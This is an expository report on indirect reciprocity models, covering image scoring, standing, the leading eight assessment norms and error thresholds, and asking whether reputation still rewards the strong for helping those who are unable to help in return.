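# Indirect reciprocity among unequals: when helping the weak is rewarded

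## How reputation sustains helping, and the ways individuals can be unequal

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation sustained by reputation. Someone helps, third parties see it or hear of it, and some of them later help the helper. Biologists and economists use the idea to explain why people so often help strangers they will probably never meet again. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the human motive to give aid is "largely influenced by the praise and blame of his fellow men", and Sigmund (2015) begins with that remark in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, a survey of the modern theory. The theory goes back to work in the 1980s by the economist Robert Sugden and the biologist Richard Alexander, and computer models followed in the late 1990s.

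Most of those models describe equals, who can all give the same help, sacrifice the same amount to give it, and need help equally often. Real populations include children, sick people and bankrupt people, who can receive help but give little or none back. Does reputation still reward those who help them, even as the gap between strong and weak widens? The same question would arise for humans living among AI systems far more capable than they are.

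### The donation game

The usual model is the donation game. Two people meet and are randomly assigned the roles of donor and recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit b at a smaller personal cost c. If a mechanic spends an hour on a stranger's car and saves the stranger four hours by the roadside, for example, c is 1 and b is 4. If the donor refuses, neither person gains or loses anything.

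A person who takes one turn as donor and one as recipient gains 3 if everybody helps when asked, and nothing if nobody helps. But in any single encounter the donor is 1 better off refusing, whatever other people do. In evolutionary versions of the game, higher-earning strategies spread through reproduction or imitation, so refusal takes over unless donors who help somehow get that 1 back.

In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) discusses five mechanisms that could do so and gives a simple rule for each. Two of them are forms of reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, the recipient repays the donor at a later meeting. This can work only if the chance that the same two people meet again exceeds c/b, which is one in four in the example. In indirect reciprocity, a third party repays the donor, so the original pair need never meet again.

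The corresponding condition is q > c/b, where q is the chance that the next donor knows what a person did last time. Suppose that donors refuse anyone they know to have refused help, and help everyone else, including people they know nothing about. Someone who helped will receive b at the next turn as recipient. Someone who refused will receive b only if the donor does not know, which has a chance of 1 − q. Helping therefore adds qb to what a person can expect to receive, and the helper gives up c, so helping is worthwhile when qb is greater than c. Nowak and Sigmund published this condition in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). If b = 4 and c = 1, a helper gives up 1 and can expect to gain 2 when q is one half. When q is one fifth, the expected gain is only 0.8, and a person is better off refusing.

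A low-capacity recipient is someone who needs help and can give little or nothing to anyone in return. Direct reciprocity offers little or no reward for helping such a person, because the reward would have to come from the recipient. Under indirect reciprocity, the reward comes from other people, so the donor can still be rewarded, depending on how onlookers judge the act.

The effect of q also depends on what happens to a person's reputation when nobody sees them act. Kim and Murase (2025) compared two possibilities in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*. If the reputation fades to "unknown" with some probability, cooperation needs qb > c, as before. If an unseen act instead leaves the old reputation in place, the condition no longer depends on the chance of being seen. When observers catch one act in ten, each act affects reputation a tenth as often,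 but the reputation it earns lasts ten times as long, so the two effects cancel exactly. They do not cancel if people leave the population before observers have had time to reassess them, or if observers hold private opinions and do not share them.

### Image scoring and its flaw

Observers need an assessment rule to turn a donor's act into a new reputation. Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring is the simplest such rule. It counts every act of help as good and every refusal as bad. The discriminator strategy helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses the rest. Discriminators limit the success of unconditional refusers by withholding help from them.

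But withholding help from a known refuser is itself a refusal. A discriminator who does so saves 1 but carries a bad reputation into the next encounter, where he may lose 4 because of it. Helping the refuser is therefore more profitable, but if everyone does so, refusers go unpunished and the system no longer deters refusal. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes this double bind as the Achilles heel of image scoring.

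*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives a general condition for when helping is a donor's best choice. It depends on how much more likely the donor is to end up with a good reputation after helping than after refusing. Helping is best if this difference in probability, multiplied by the long-run value of a good reputation, exceeds c, and refusing is best if the product is less than c. In a population of discriminators whose assessment rule ignores the donor's own past, the long-run value of a good reputation is b. Under image scoring the difference is 1 whoever the recipient is, so the product is b, which exceeds c. Helping is therefore best even when the recipient is a notorious refuser, which means that discriminating is never the best choice.

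When q > c/b, helping beats refusing for someone surrounded by discriminators, but this condition does not ensure that the discriminators will persist. Sigmund follows a mixed population of unconditional helpers, unconditional refusers and discriminators in which intended help occasionally fails. Cooperation can stay high for a long time, but random shocks eventually push the population into universal refusal.

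Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein challenged image scoring in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001). According to the review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, they modelled a population with a more complex structure and found that a different assessment rule establishes cooperation better.

### Standing

The solution Leimar and Hammerstein favoured comes from Sugden's 1986 book. Under his rule, called standing, everyone begins with a good reputation and loses it by refusing to help a recipient who has a good one. Observers treat refusing a recipient with a bad reputation as justified, so discriminators can do so without losing their own good reputation.

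In the general condition, the difference between helping and refusing is still 1 when the recipient is good, so helping is worth b and the donor should help. When the recipient is bad, the simplest version of standing leaves the donor with a good reputation either way, so the difference is zero. Helping then earns nothing, and the donor should refuse and keep the 1. The discriminator's behavior now also gives the donor the highest payoff.

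It is less certain whether people judge each other this way. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* points out that most experimental results fit scoring and standing equally well, which led Milinski and colleagues to design an experiment to tell them apart. Sigmund interprets their results as showing that many players look only at the act, possibly because tracking everyone's circumstances is mentally taxing. He also notes that eBay's ratings support a high level of honesty without taking into account the reputation of the customer who gives the rating. Standing is the better rule in theory, but it requires observers to know more, and they would need to know still more to judge people of unequal means fairly.

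### The leading eight

Standing is one of several fixes, and in 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for all of them. They let observers use three facts: what the donor did, the donor's reputation and the recipient's reputation. Each fact has two values, which makes eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. A donor who looks at both reputations can behave in 16 ways, so there are 4,096 combinations of rule and behaviour.

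Only eight of these kept cooperation high and were evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare individual who behaves differently earns less when nearly everyone else uses it. All eight rules assign the same reputation in five of the eight possible situations. Helping a good recipient earns a good reputation, whatever the donor's own reputation was, and refusing a good recipient earns a bad one. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. Each of the other three situations can be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. The table shows how each rule treats refusals, and its last column covers a good donor who helps a bad recipient. The labels and verdicts follow Glynatsi and colleagues.

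| Rule | Any donor refuses a good recipient | Good donor refuses a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | Good donor helps a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | bad | stays good | stays bad | stays good |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | stays good | stays bad | becomes bad |
| L3 (simple standing) | bad | stays good | becomes good | stays good |
| L4 | bad | stays good | becomes good | stays good |
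| L5 | bad | stays good | becomes good | becomes bad |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | stays good | becomes good | becomes bad |
| L7 (staying) | bad | stays good | stays bad | stays good |
| L8 (judging) | bad | stays good | stays bad | becomes bad |

Two columns matter especially for the weak. Under L2, L5, L6 and L8, a good donor loses her good reputation by helping someone whose reputation is bad. The first column contains no exceptions. Observers disregard why the donor refused under all eight norms, so someone who wanted to help but had nothing to give gets the same bad reputation as a miser.

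"Stable" here means only that no other way of behaving can invade while everyone keeps judging by the same rule. A different way of judging might still spread. In Sigmund's analysis of a population where some observers use L3 and others use L6, neither group has an advantage, and the mixture persists.

A more serious limitation is that the eight depend on everyone agreeing about who is good. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe and colleagues found that most of the eight fail to evolve when observers keep private, imperfect records. Stern judging does badly under these conditions. Sigmund reports simulations by Uchida in which even a small gap in information left stern judges with opinions no better than coin tosses, while users of the milder L3 still agreed about most people.

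### Stability when people make mistakes

The early results on the leading eight held for errors that were vanishingly rare. Glynatsi and colleagues removed that restriction for populations with shared reputations. They allow an observer to assign the wrong reputation (with probability μ), a donor who means to help to fail (probability e) and a refusal to pass for help (probability d). For L3 and L6 cooperation is stable exactly when

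b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − d)].

If all three errors occur a tenth of the time, the benefit must be at least 1.54 times the cost. The mechanic's hour is well above this threshold, since its benefit is four times its cost. L3 and L6 share a threshold, which is surprising because L6 had usually outperformed the other seven rules in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that L6's advantage is that people who deviate from it lose more than people who deviate from L3. L7 tolerates the widest range of errors. Under L7, an encounter with a bad recipient doesn't change the donor's reputation, so reputations last longer and a good one is worth more.

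In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) let observers also consider the recipient's behaviour, which gives 1,048,576 combinations of rule and behaviour. They tested these in every two-person dilemma in which mutual cooperation is the best joint outcome. All of the leading eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game. Only L2 is also stable in the other classes, at least in the limit of rare errors. Under L2, a person with a bad reputation regains a good one by helping any recipient, good or bad, which someone with nothing to give cannot do.

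*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) replaces evolution with individual learning and finds a familiar condition. If reputations are fully known, all eight hold up as long as the weight learners put on the future exceeds c/b. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) studies groups instead of pairs and finds 128 assessment rules that resist free riding. These rules share the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt", so helping stops if even one member has a bad reputation.

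### Ways of being unequal

All of these models give everyone the same b, the same c and the same turns as donor and recipient. Relaxing these assumptions allows four kinds of inequality, whose effects do not all go in the same direction.

People can differ in the cost of giving. Giving away a meal barely affects a rich household but leaves a poor one without supper. This cost is the c in the condition qb > c, so with b = 4 and q = 0.5, a donor whose cost is 1 gains by helping and a donor whose cost is 3 loses. Leimar and Hammerstein also modelled individuals with different costs of giving.

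Individuals can differ in how much benefit they give. An hour of a surgeon's time does more for an injured stranger than an hour of a passer-by's. Capacity here means how much benefit an individual can give for a given cost, and it is zero for someone who can never help. As long as observers look only at whether a donor helped, greater capacity increases what her recipients get but doesn't change her own incentive to help, because her reward is the help that other people give her.

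Individuals also differ in how often they are asked for help. Someone with a well-known talent or a large house may face many requests for each occasion on which she needs anything herself. Each request burdens her, and she has few chances to benefit from having helped. People also differ in how often they need help. A good reputation is very useful to a person who is often ill, though illness may also prevent her from earning one.

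In real life, these differences occur together. Wealthy people tend to sacrifice less when they give, which favours helping, but they also tend to need help less often, so they gain less from a good reputation. The net effect depends on the sizes of these two effects and on who meets whom. In most of these models recipients are chosen at random, whereas under partner choice people pick whom to deal with.

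Inability can be temporary, or it can be permanent and affect the same people every time. The standard models already include the temporary kind as error. Peña and colleagues attribute failed attempts to help to a lack of ability, time or energy, and Glynatsi and colleagues attribute them to a lack of resources. These errors are equally likely for everyone, and someone who fails to help today can probably help tomorrow and recover their reputation.

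Population averages don't show whether everyone sometimes fails to help or a few people can never help. Under stern judging with no other errors, if a tenth of all intended help fails and the failures affect everyone equally, each person has a good reputation about 91% of the time and receives help on about 82% of the occasions when they need it. If instead a tenth of the population can never help and the rest always can, the averages are the same, but the able receive help 90% of the time and the unable 8%. An unable person has a good reputation only after refusing someone with a bad reputation, who in this population is always another unable person.

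## Whether a strong individual needs a good reputation

A good reputation benefits a donor only if the donor will need help later. A strong individual may rarely need help, or may need things that few others can supply. Does such an individual still gain by helping the weak? We assume for now that weak recipients are in good standing, although people who are unable to help often would not be under the leading eight rules.

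### What a good reputation is worth

Under simple standing (L3), a donor's reputation depends only on her latest decision, so a bad reputation lasts until she is next asked for help and can restore it. If she refuses a request, she therefore loses the help she would have received before the next one. In the model of Glynatsi and colleagues, a person is equally likely to be donor or recipient, so she needs help once, on average, between two requests for hers, which makes a good reputation worth b.

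Now let the odds be unequal. Say that an individual needs help u times for every d requests she receives (d is a count of requests here, no longer an error rate), and that a share w of the donors she might meet are able to help. Let V be the advantage of a good reputation over a bad one, and let p = d/(u + d) be the chance that her next encounter puts her in the donor's role. If it does, she earns a fresh reputation and the old advantage ends. If she is the recipient instead, a good reputation brings her wb on average and she keeps it. So V = (1 − p)(wb + V), which gives V = (u/d) × w × b. One act of help pays when

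(u/d) × w × b > c.

When u = d and w = 1, this reduces to the familiar condition b > c. This report adds the step from equal to unequal odds, which is simple arithmetic applied to the formula of Glynatsi and colleagues but is not in their paper.

In the condition, b is the benefit the donor gets when others help her. Among unequals, this can differ from the benefit she gives the present recipient. The condition doesn't include that second benefit or the recipient's capacity. A mechanic earns the same reputation for repairing the car of someone who will never help anyone as for repairing a surgeon's car. The recipient's weakness matters only if observers treat weak recipients differently, for example by excusing donors who turn them away.

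The donor's own strength does matter. In the mechanic example, c is again 1, and we can assume that being helped is worth 4 to her as well. If she breaks down as often as others ask her for help, u/d is 1, and with w = 1 each hour she gives brings back 4. If she instead receives ten requests for every breakdown of her own, u/d is 0.1 and each hour brings back 0.4 on average, so she does better to refuse and accept a bad reputation. She would then help only if b were more than ten times c.

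Mistakes raise this threshold further. If each of the three kinds of error in the previous section occurs at a rate of one in ten, the threshold is multiplied by 1.54, so the mechanic who is seldom in need would require a benefit more than 15 times the cost. Longer-lasting reputations lower the threshold. Under L7, for example, only requests from people in good standing count towards d. If half of all requests come from people with bad reputations, the mechanic's threshold falls from 10 to 5.

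Strength usually lowers the cost of helping as well. If the same mechanic becomes skilled enough to do the repair in six minutes, c falls from 1 to 0.1, and her expected return of 0.4 is again four times what she gives up. Her incentive stays the same if her costs and needs shrink by the same factor, but disappears if her needs shrink faster. At u = 0, she has no incentive to help at any positive cost.

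### Who is left to repay the strong

The remaining term, w, depends on the other individuals. If the weak can give almost nothing, w is roughly the share of donors who are strong. The table gives the value that b/c must exceed.

| Share of donors able to help (w) | Needs help as often as asked (u/d = 1) | Needs help a tenth as often (u/d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

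In practice u/d and w are connected, because a population with many weak members also has many people asking for help. Suppose a share w of the population is strong, requests fall evenly on everybody, and the average person needs help n times a year while a strong person needs it n′ times. Everyone then receives n requests a year, so u/d for a strong person is n′/n, and the product (u/d) × w is wn′/n, the fraction of all requests that come from the strong. The result is the same if needy people learn to ask only the strong, because each strong person then receives 1/w times as many requests, but every donor asked is able to help.

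So the strong have an incentive to help everybody only if they make more than a fraction c/b of all requests themselves. When b is four times c, for example, they must make more than a quarter of the requests. This is because they lose c every time they help, but gain b only when they need help and receive it. The incentive shrinks towards nothing as the weak become more numerous or more needy, or as the strong become more self-sufficient.

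That leaves only other strong individuals to provide the rewards. They could avoid having to help the weak by rewarding only help given to one another. Whether they do so depends on the norm they share, and in the model in *Socially Enforced Nepotism* (Jones, 2016), stable norms vary widely in how equally they reward people of unequal ability.

### The nearest published models

A short search found no published donation-game model in which reputation matters and individuals need help at different rates. Some related models include unequal rates of asking for help or giving it.

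Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, study services paid for in scrip, a private currency. In each round one agent requests a service, those able to provide it decide whether to volunteer, and the requester pays the chosen volunteer one dollar of scrip. Agents differ in how often they make requests, how likely they are to be able to serve one, and how much they lose by serving and gain by being served. For a large population of patient agents, it is nearly optimal to volunteer only while one's balance is below some threshold. An agent sets the threshold by comparing what she loses by working now with the discounted value of the request that the extra dollar will eventually buy. An agent who seldom makes requests takes a long time to spend her scrip, so she stops volunteering at a lower balance.

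That is close to the position of the strong individual with a low u/d. But the weak are much worse off than under standing, because the recipient has to pay and an agent with no money gets no service.

Kash and colleagues also describe a real babysitting cooperative on Capitol Hill, where parents paid one another in coupons. When the cooperative issued too many, most couples felt they had plenty and no longer wanted to give up an evening to earn more. Another real case is the file-sharing network Gnutella, where one percent of users satisfied about half of all requests. These users gave far more than they could expect to get back, and Kash and colleagues treat them as altruists who are willing to serve unpaid. A few altruists make ordinary agents better off, but when there are too many, ordinary agents stop serving altogether and leave the work to them.

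*Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents* (Xu, Song and van der Schaar, 2013) presents a model that uses ratings instead of money to motivate agents to share information with their neighbours on a network. Software attached to each agent raises or lowers that agent's rating according to whether it shared as much as the protocol recommended. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier theory on rating systems mostly assumed identical agents who meet at random. When agents have different neighbours, a rule that motivates some may fail to motivate others, and in the worst case one agent's refusal spreads until nobody shares.

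In one of their examples, four agents pool noisy measurements, and the group does best when each agent receives one unit of information in total. If the agents form a ring, each can give one unit and receive one. If they form a star, the agent at the centre has to give one unit to each of the other three and receives only one unit in return. By their payoff formula, the central agent gains 2 from what it receives and loses 3 from what it gives, a net loss of 1 in every period. It could get at least 0 by sharing nothing. No threat to its rating can therefore make it follow the plan that is best for the group, so a workable protocol has to require it to share less.

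In the simulations in *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks* (Iwagami and Masuda, 2009), well-connected players do better by cooperating. The most generous strategy first takes hold among the players with the most contacts and then spreads to the rest. But those players practise upstream reciprocity, in which people who have received help then help somebody else, whatever that person's reputation. A player with many contacts also has many potential helpers, so being well connected is not the same as rarely needing help.

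### Reversals of fortune

Someone who is strong today may be weak next year, so helping others can benefit her even if she needs nothing now. Whitlock, Davis and Yeaman (2007), in *The costs and benefits of resource sharing*, work out how quickly fortunes have to change for this to happen. They start with vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for hungry roost-mates. A bat starves after about two nights without food, whereas a bat that has just fed loses little by giving some away, because extra food improves its chances of survival less and less as it fills up. If survival rose in a straight line with food, the giver would lose exactly what the receiver gained, and sharing could never produce a net benefit.

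In the model, each individual is in a high state with probability g and otherwise in a low state. Between rounds, a high individual falls to the low state with probability p_hl, and a low individual rises with probability p_lh. Everyone meets a random partner in each round, and only a high individual can help, and only if the partner is low. Cheaters never help, while discriminators help unless they know the partner is a cheater.

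Refusing while in the high state costs an individual its good reputation for one round. Having nothing to give while in the low state costs it nothing, so the assessment rule is a form of standing that also excuses the poor. Cheaters cannot invade a population of discriminators if

c/b < J × m × s.

Here m is the chance that others remember a refusal in the next round, and s is the chance that an individual survives and stays in the population until then. J is the probability that a cheater now in the low state refused somebody in the previous round:

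J = [g p_hl / (g p_hl + (1 − g)(1 − p_lh))] × (1 − g).

The fraction in brackets is the share of low individuals who were high one round earlier. The last factor, 1 − g, is the chance that their partner in that earlier round was low and so could be refused help. Discriminators can punish a cheater only when it needs help, and they know to do so only if it could have helped someone in the previous round and refused.

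Suppose that half the population is in each state, that memory is perfect and that everyone survives, so m and s are both 1. If individuals switch state with probability 0.5 per round, half of those who are low now were high before. J is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and b must be more than four times c. If they switch with probability 0.1, J is 0.05 and b must be more than 20 times c. If nobody ever switches, J is 0 and no benefit is large enough. Even if everyone switches every round, J is 0.5 and b must be more than twice c. Weaker memory or lower survival raises these thresholds. With m = 0.8 and s = 0.9, for example, the threshold of 4 becomes about 5.6.

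Discriminators also have to be common for the system to work. With J = 0.25, perfect memory and survival, and b eight times c, they earn more than cheaters only once they make up about 43% of a population of only those two strategies. Cheaters cannot invade a pure population of discriminators directly, but unconditional givers can drift in because they do equally well when there is nobody to punish. If unconditional givers become common enough, cheaters can then invade.

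The thresholds are high partly because Whitlock and colleagues let a refusal count against an individual for only one round. They note that longer memory would help discriminators. The effect is large. Suppose a refusal instead counts until the individual next has an opportunity to give, as under simple standing. In the population that is half high and half low, everyone gives and receives equally often over a long life. If nobody dies, the value of a good reputation is then b at any switching rate above zero, and the condition becomes b > c.

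The speed of change matters again when individuals can die. With a 1% risk of death per round and the longer memory, b/c has to exceed about 1.1 if individuals switch with probability 0.1, about 2 if the probability is 0.01, and about 11 if it is 0.001. Slow reversals are therefore compatible with reciprocity, provided that people live long enough to experience them and that others still remember, but a strong individual who is certain never to become weak doesn't need a good reputation as insurance.

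### When one class is usually better off

Permanent differences between groups are harder to overcome. Whitlock and colleagues extend their model to two classes, such as old and young or rich and poor, whose members spend different fractions of their time in the high state. Write R for the richer class and P for the poorer. Sharing between them resists cheaters only if both of these conditions hold:

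c_R/b_R < s_R × J × m × [g_P(1 − g_R)] / [g_R(1 − g_P)]

c_P/b_P < s_P × J′ × m × [g_R(1 − g_P)] / [g_P(1 − g_R)].

J and J′ are the versions of J for the two kinds of pairing. The fractions in square brackets compare how often a class can receive with how often it has to give, so they play the same role as (u/d) × w. Suppose the rich are in the high state 90% of the time and the poor 10%. In 81 rounds out of 100, a rich individual is high and its poor partner is low, so the rich one should give. The rich individual is low and the poor partner high in only one round. The bracket is therefore 1/81 in the rich condition and 81 in the poor condition.

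Even with perfect memory and survival, the rich individual needs b/c to exceed 81/J. The appendix in which Whitlock and colleagues derive these conditions attaches the class labels to J inconsistently, but the threshold is at least 81 on any reading because J is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

The threshold can be calculated more exactly for a simple case in which everyone's state is drawn afresh each round and memory and survival are still perfect. A rich individual who gives in one round gains from it in the next only if it is then low (probability 0.1) and meets a poor partner who is high (also 0.1). The probability of both is 0.01, so the benefit b must be more than 100 times the cost c. A poor individual who gives will be low in the next round with probability 0.9 and will meet a rich partner who is high with probability 0.9, so a benefit of 1.24 times the cost is enough. The rich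 therefore have almost no reason to keep a good reputation with the poor, although the poor have a strong reason to keep one with them.

These figures apply only when individuals meet no one from their own class, which excludes the partners who matter most to the strong, other strong individuals. If the two classes were equally large, everyone met everyone, and a single reputation counted in all encounters, half of all partners would be in the high state in any round. A strong individual's chance of a return tomorrow would rise to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and its threshold would fall from 100 to 20. The lower threshold is much better for the weak, but still demanding.

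Whitlock and colleagues conclude that reciprocity should rarely lead unrelated animals of different classes to share food. They expect such sharing mostly between relatives, because selection can favor a gift that helps a relative reproduce even if nobody returns it. When they reviewed the evidence in 2007, the only well-supported cases of reciprocal food sharing outside humans were in chimpanzees and vampire bats, and kinship explained part of the sharing in both.

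They also mention that reversals may not be needed when there are several resources, because each individual can be rich in one and poor in another at the same time. A strong individual who never runs short of food may still want protection, or some nutrient she cannot find herself. The value of u depends on whether she needs anything that others have, which need not be the thing she gives away. Having several resources does not help people who have nothing to offer, except through third parties who value help given to those people.

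### Direct reciprocity among unequals

Inequality is a greater obstacle when the recipient has to return the help. In Whitlock and colleagues' model of direct reciprocity, both partners must switch states before the recipient can help the donor. With half the population in each state and a switching chance of 0.1, the probability that a given high-low pair was in the reverse states one round earlier is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The benefit then has to be more than 100 times the cost, compared with 20 times under indirect reciprocity, where any partner in the high state can return the help.

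Leverage is also the central problem in the work of Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*. They study a repeated public goods game. In each round player i receives an endowment e_i and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity r_i, which lies between 1 and the number of players n, and then divides the pot equally among all players. Another round follows with probability δ. Full cooperation, in which all players always contribute everything, can be an equilibrium if and only if every player with an endowment satisfies

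δ × (sum of r_j e_j over the other players) / n ≥ (1 − r_i/n) × e_i.

The left side is the discounted value of what the others' contributions bring a player in the next round. The right side is what she gains by keeping her endowment in this one. A player who owns nearly everything gains a lot by withholding, and the others have too little to withhold from her. With two players who each have a productivity of 1.6, cooperation is possible only if the richer has at most 4δ times the endowment of the poorer. Even if the game were certain to continue, cooperation would be impossible once one player received more than 80% of the total.

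But moderate inequality can help when players also differ in productivity. Hauser and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with pairs of players, using five combinations of endowment and productivity. The last column of the table shows the result of applying their condition to each combination.

| Treatment | Endowments of players 1 and 2 | Productivities | Lowest δ that permits full cooperation |
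|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | none |

Pairs with aligned inequality, where the more productive player had more to give, produced the largest gains of all five treatments. Most richer players in these pairs gave the same share of their endowment as the poorer player, which was three times as much in absolute terms. When the less productive player was richer, cooperation quickly broke down, and the richer player often gave only the same absolute amount as the poorer one.

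Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to groups of any size in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*. They compare two ways of dividing a fixed total endowment. The most resilient division lets cooperation survive at the lowest possible δ, and the most efficient division produces the largest total payoff at a given δ. Both give more to the more productive players, but when they differ, the efficient division is always more unequal.

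For three players with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, the most resilient division is about 51%, 26% and 23%, and yields a total payoff of 2.03 per unit of endowment. With δ = 0.3, the most efficient division is about 59%, 33% and 8%, and yields 2.17. When Hübner and colleagues simulated players who learn by trial and error, the best-performing divisions lay between these two kinds, and were closer to the more equal, resilient kind when conditions were noisier.

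If productivities stay the same, the most resilient division of endowments approaches perfect equality as the group grows. With a top productivity of 2.7, the largest endowment in that division is at most 6.7 times the smallest in a group of three, and at most 1.06 times in a group of 30.

These results come from a public goods game, in which contributors get back part of what they give. A player with a productivity of 1.9 in a pair recovers 95 cents of every dollar she contributes, so her net cost is 5 cents and it makes sense to give her money. A donor in the donation game recovers nothing from the gift itself, so the results don't show that inequality also encourages the strong to help the weak. Being strong makes a donor more willing to help only if it lowers c, and even then she has to need something from the people who observe her.

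The public goods game also protects players who have nothing, because nobody can exclude them from an equal share of the pot. In some cases, the efficient division leaves the least productive player with no endowment. Hübner and colleagues count such a player as fully cooperative because she has no endowment to withhold. In a donation game, by contrast, individual donors can refuse to help her, and whether they do depends on how observers have judged her failure to give.

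## How observers judge someone who is unable to help

People who have nothing to give are still asked for help and have to refuse. Some papers call this involuntary refusal phenotypic defection, and an onlooker may not be able to tell it from a refusal by choice. Suppose a stranded driver asks two passers-by for a lift into town. One has a car but does not want to lose the time, and the other has no car, so both refuse. Under image scoring, an observer gives both a bad reputation. An observer who follows any of the leading eight rules does the same if the driver has a good reputation.

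Panchanathan and Boyd's *A tale of two defectors* (2003) points out that image scoring requires observers to know only what people did, whereas standing also requires them to know people's intent. Observers who use standing infer that intent from the recipient's reputation. If the driver is a known miser, they consider the refusal deserved. But they can't tell from the driver's reputation whether the passer-by had a car.

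### How involuntary refusal can stabilise cooperation

Mistaking the poor for the selfish harms the poor, but may help keep everyone else cooperating. As in the model of Whitlock and colleagues, unconditional helpers earn as much as discriminators when there is nobody to punish, so they can spread by chance and make it possible for selfish refusers to spread too.

Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999), in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*, proposed that involuntary refusal prevents this drift. If some people are always unable to help, there will always be people with bad reputations. Discriminators refuse to help them, while unconditional helpers keep giving up some of their own payoff to do so. The two strategies therefore no longer have equal payoffs, and discrimination remains useful even when nobody is selfish. In this account, those who are unable to help have a cooperative strategy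 and would help if they could. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reproduced the stabilising effect in simulations where a tenth of the population could not help.

Fishman developed the idea mathematically in *Indirect reciprocity among imperfect individuals* (2003). Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, explain that donors in his model fail to help when they lack resources, which happens only occasionally and by chance, and so has the same effect as an error. Everyone in the model is therefore poor occasionally rather than permanently.

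Brandt and Sigmund's own version of the model has three strategies: unconditional helpers, unconditional refusers, and discriminators who look at what the recipient did last time. In each round everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient, with different partners. Intended help fails with probability e. A discriminator knows the recipient's last act with probability q and gives strangers the benefit of the doubt. After each round another follows with probability δ. Unconditional helpers then earn more than unconditional refusers if the share of discriminators in the population exceeds

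c / [δ × q × b × (1 − e)].

With b = 4, c = 1, known reputations (q = 1), one failure in ten and an average of ten rounds (δ = 0.9), the critical share is 30.9%. Above that share, enough people punish refusal to make helping worthwhile.

Discriminators always earn an amount between what unconditional helpers and unconditional refusers earn. A discriminator who grants 80% of requests gives up 80% of what an unconditional helper gives up by helping, and gets 80% of her extra rewards. Unconditional helpers therefore do best when helping brings a net gain, and unconditional refusers do best when it brings a net loss. At the critical share, all three strategies earn the same. If a few selfish refusers then appear, they have no disadvantage, so random shocks eventually end cooperation in such a mixture.

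Fishman's result is stronger because he assumed a different distribution of rounds. If the number of rounds each individual plays is fixed in advance or follows a Poisson distribution, the mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers becomes a true attractor, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. A population of unconditional refusers is also stable, so the outcome depends on where the population starts.

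The reason is clearest with a fixed number of rounds. When a discriminator refuses someone in an early round, she saves c but may lose b later, because image scoring counts the refusal against her. In the last round, she saves c without that risk. This small gain lets discriminators make up a slightly larger share of the population than is needed to make selfish refusal unprofitable. The figures in the table come from working through the three-strategy model with b = 4, c = 1, e = 0.1 and q = 1, and are not Fishman's own.

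| Number of rounds | Share of discriminators in the stable mixture | Share needed to keep refusers out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 42% |
| 5 | 39% | 35% |
| 10 | 31.4% | 30.9% |

Unconditional helpers make up the rest of each mixture. The margin of safety is wide in short games and almost disappears by ten rounds. With ten rounds, a mixture exists at any failure rate from just above zero to about 70%. As failures become rarer, the difference in earnings that sustains the mixture shrinks in proportion, reaching zero when there are none. When failures are too common, a good reputation no longer brings enough help to cover the cost of earning it.

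The same detail explains why studies of image scoring appear to disagree. Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once errors occur, but they assumed a constant chance of another round, which gives the fragile kind of mixture. In their earlier paper *The Logic of Reprobation* (2004), Brandt and Sigmund found that scoring's success can depend on how the number of interactions varies from person to person. In their simulations, where each player kept a personal list of everyone's reputation, standing did better than scoring by most standards, but scoring could still sustain cooperation despite errors.

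Fishman assumes that all players start together and go through their rounds in step. Brandt and Sigmund note that experimenters can easily arrange this but that it is unlikely to happen naturally, since people enter and leave a community at different times. However, a mixture can also be stable without synchronised rounds. Sigmund reports several models in which people learn about more of their neighbours as they get older, and in these the mixture can repel small groups of refusers.

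People who are unable to help do not fare too badly in a population of this sort. If one person who can never help joins the ten-round mixture, discriminators refuse her once they know her record, but the 69% who help unconditionally still try to help her and succeed nine times out of ten, so she gets help about 62% of the times she needs it. A selfish refuser gets exactly the same treatment, and nobody in the population has any incentive to distinguish between the two. In the three-round mixture, where discriminators are more common, she gets help only 23% of the time.

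### Strategies missing from the analysis

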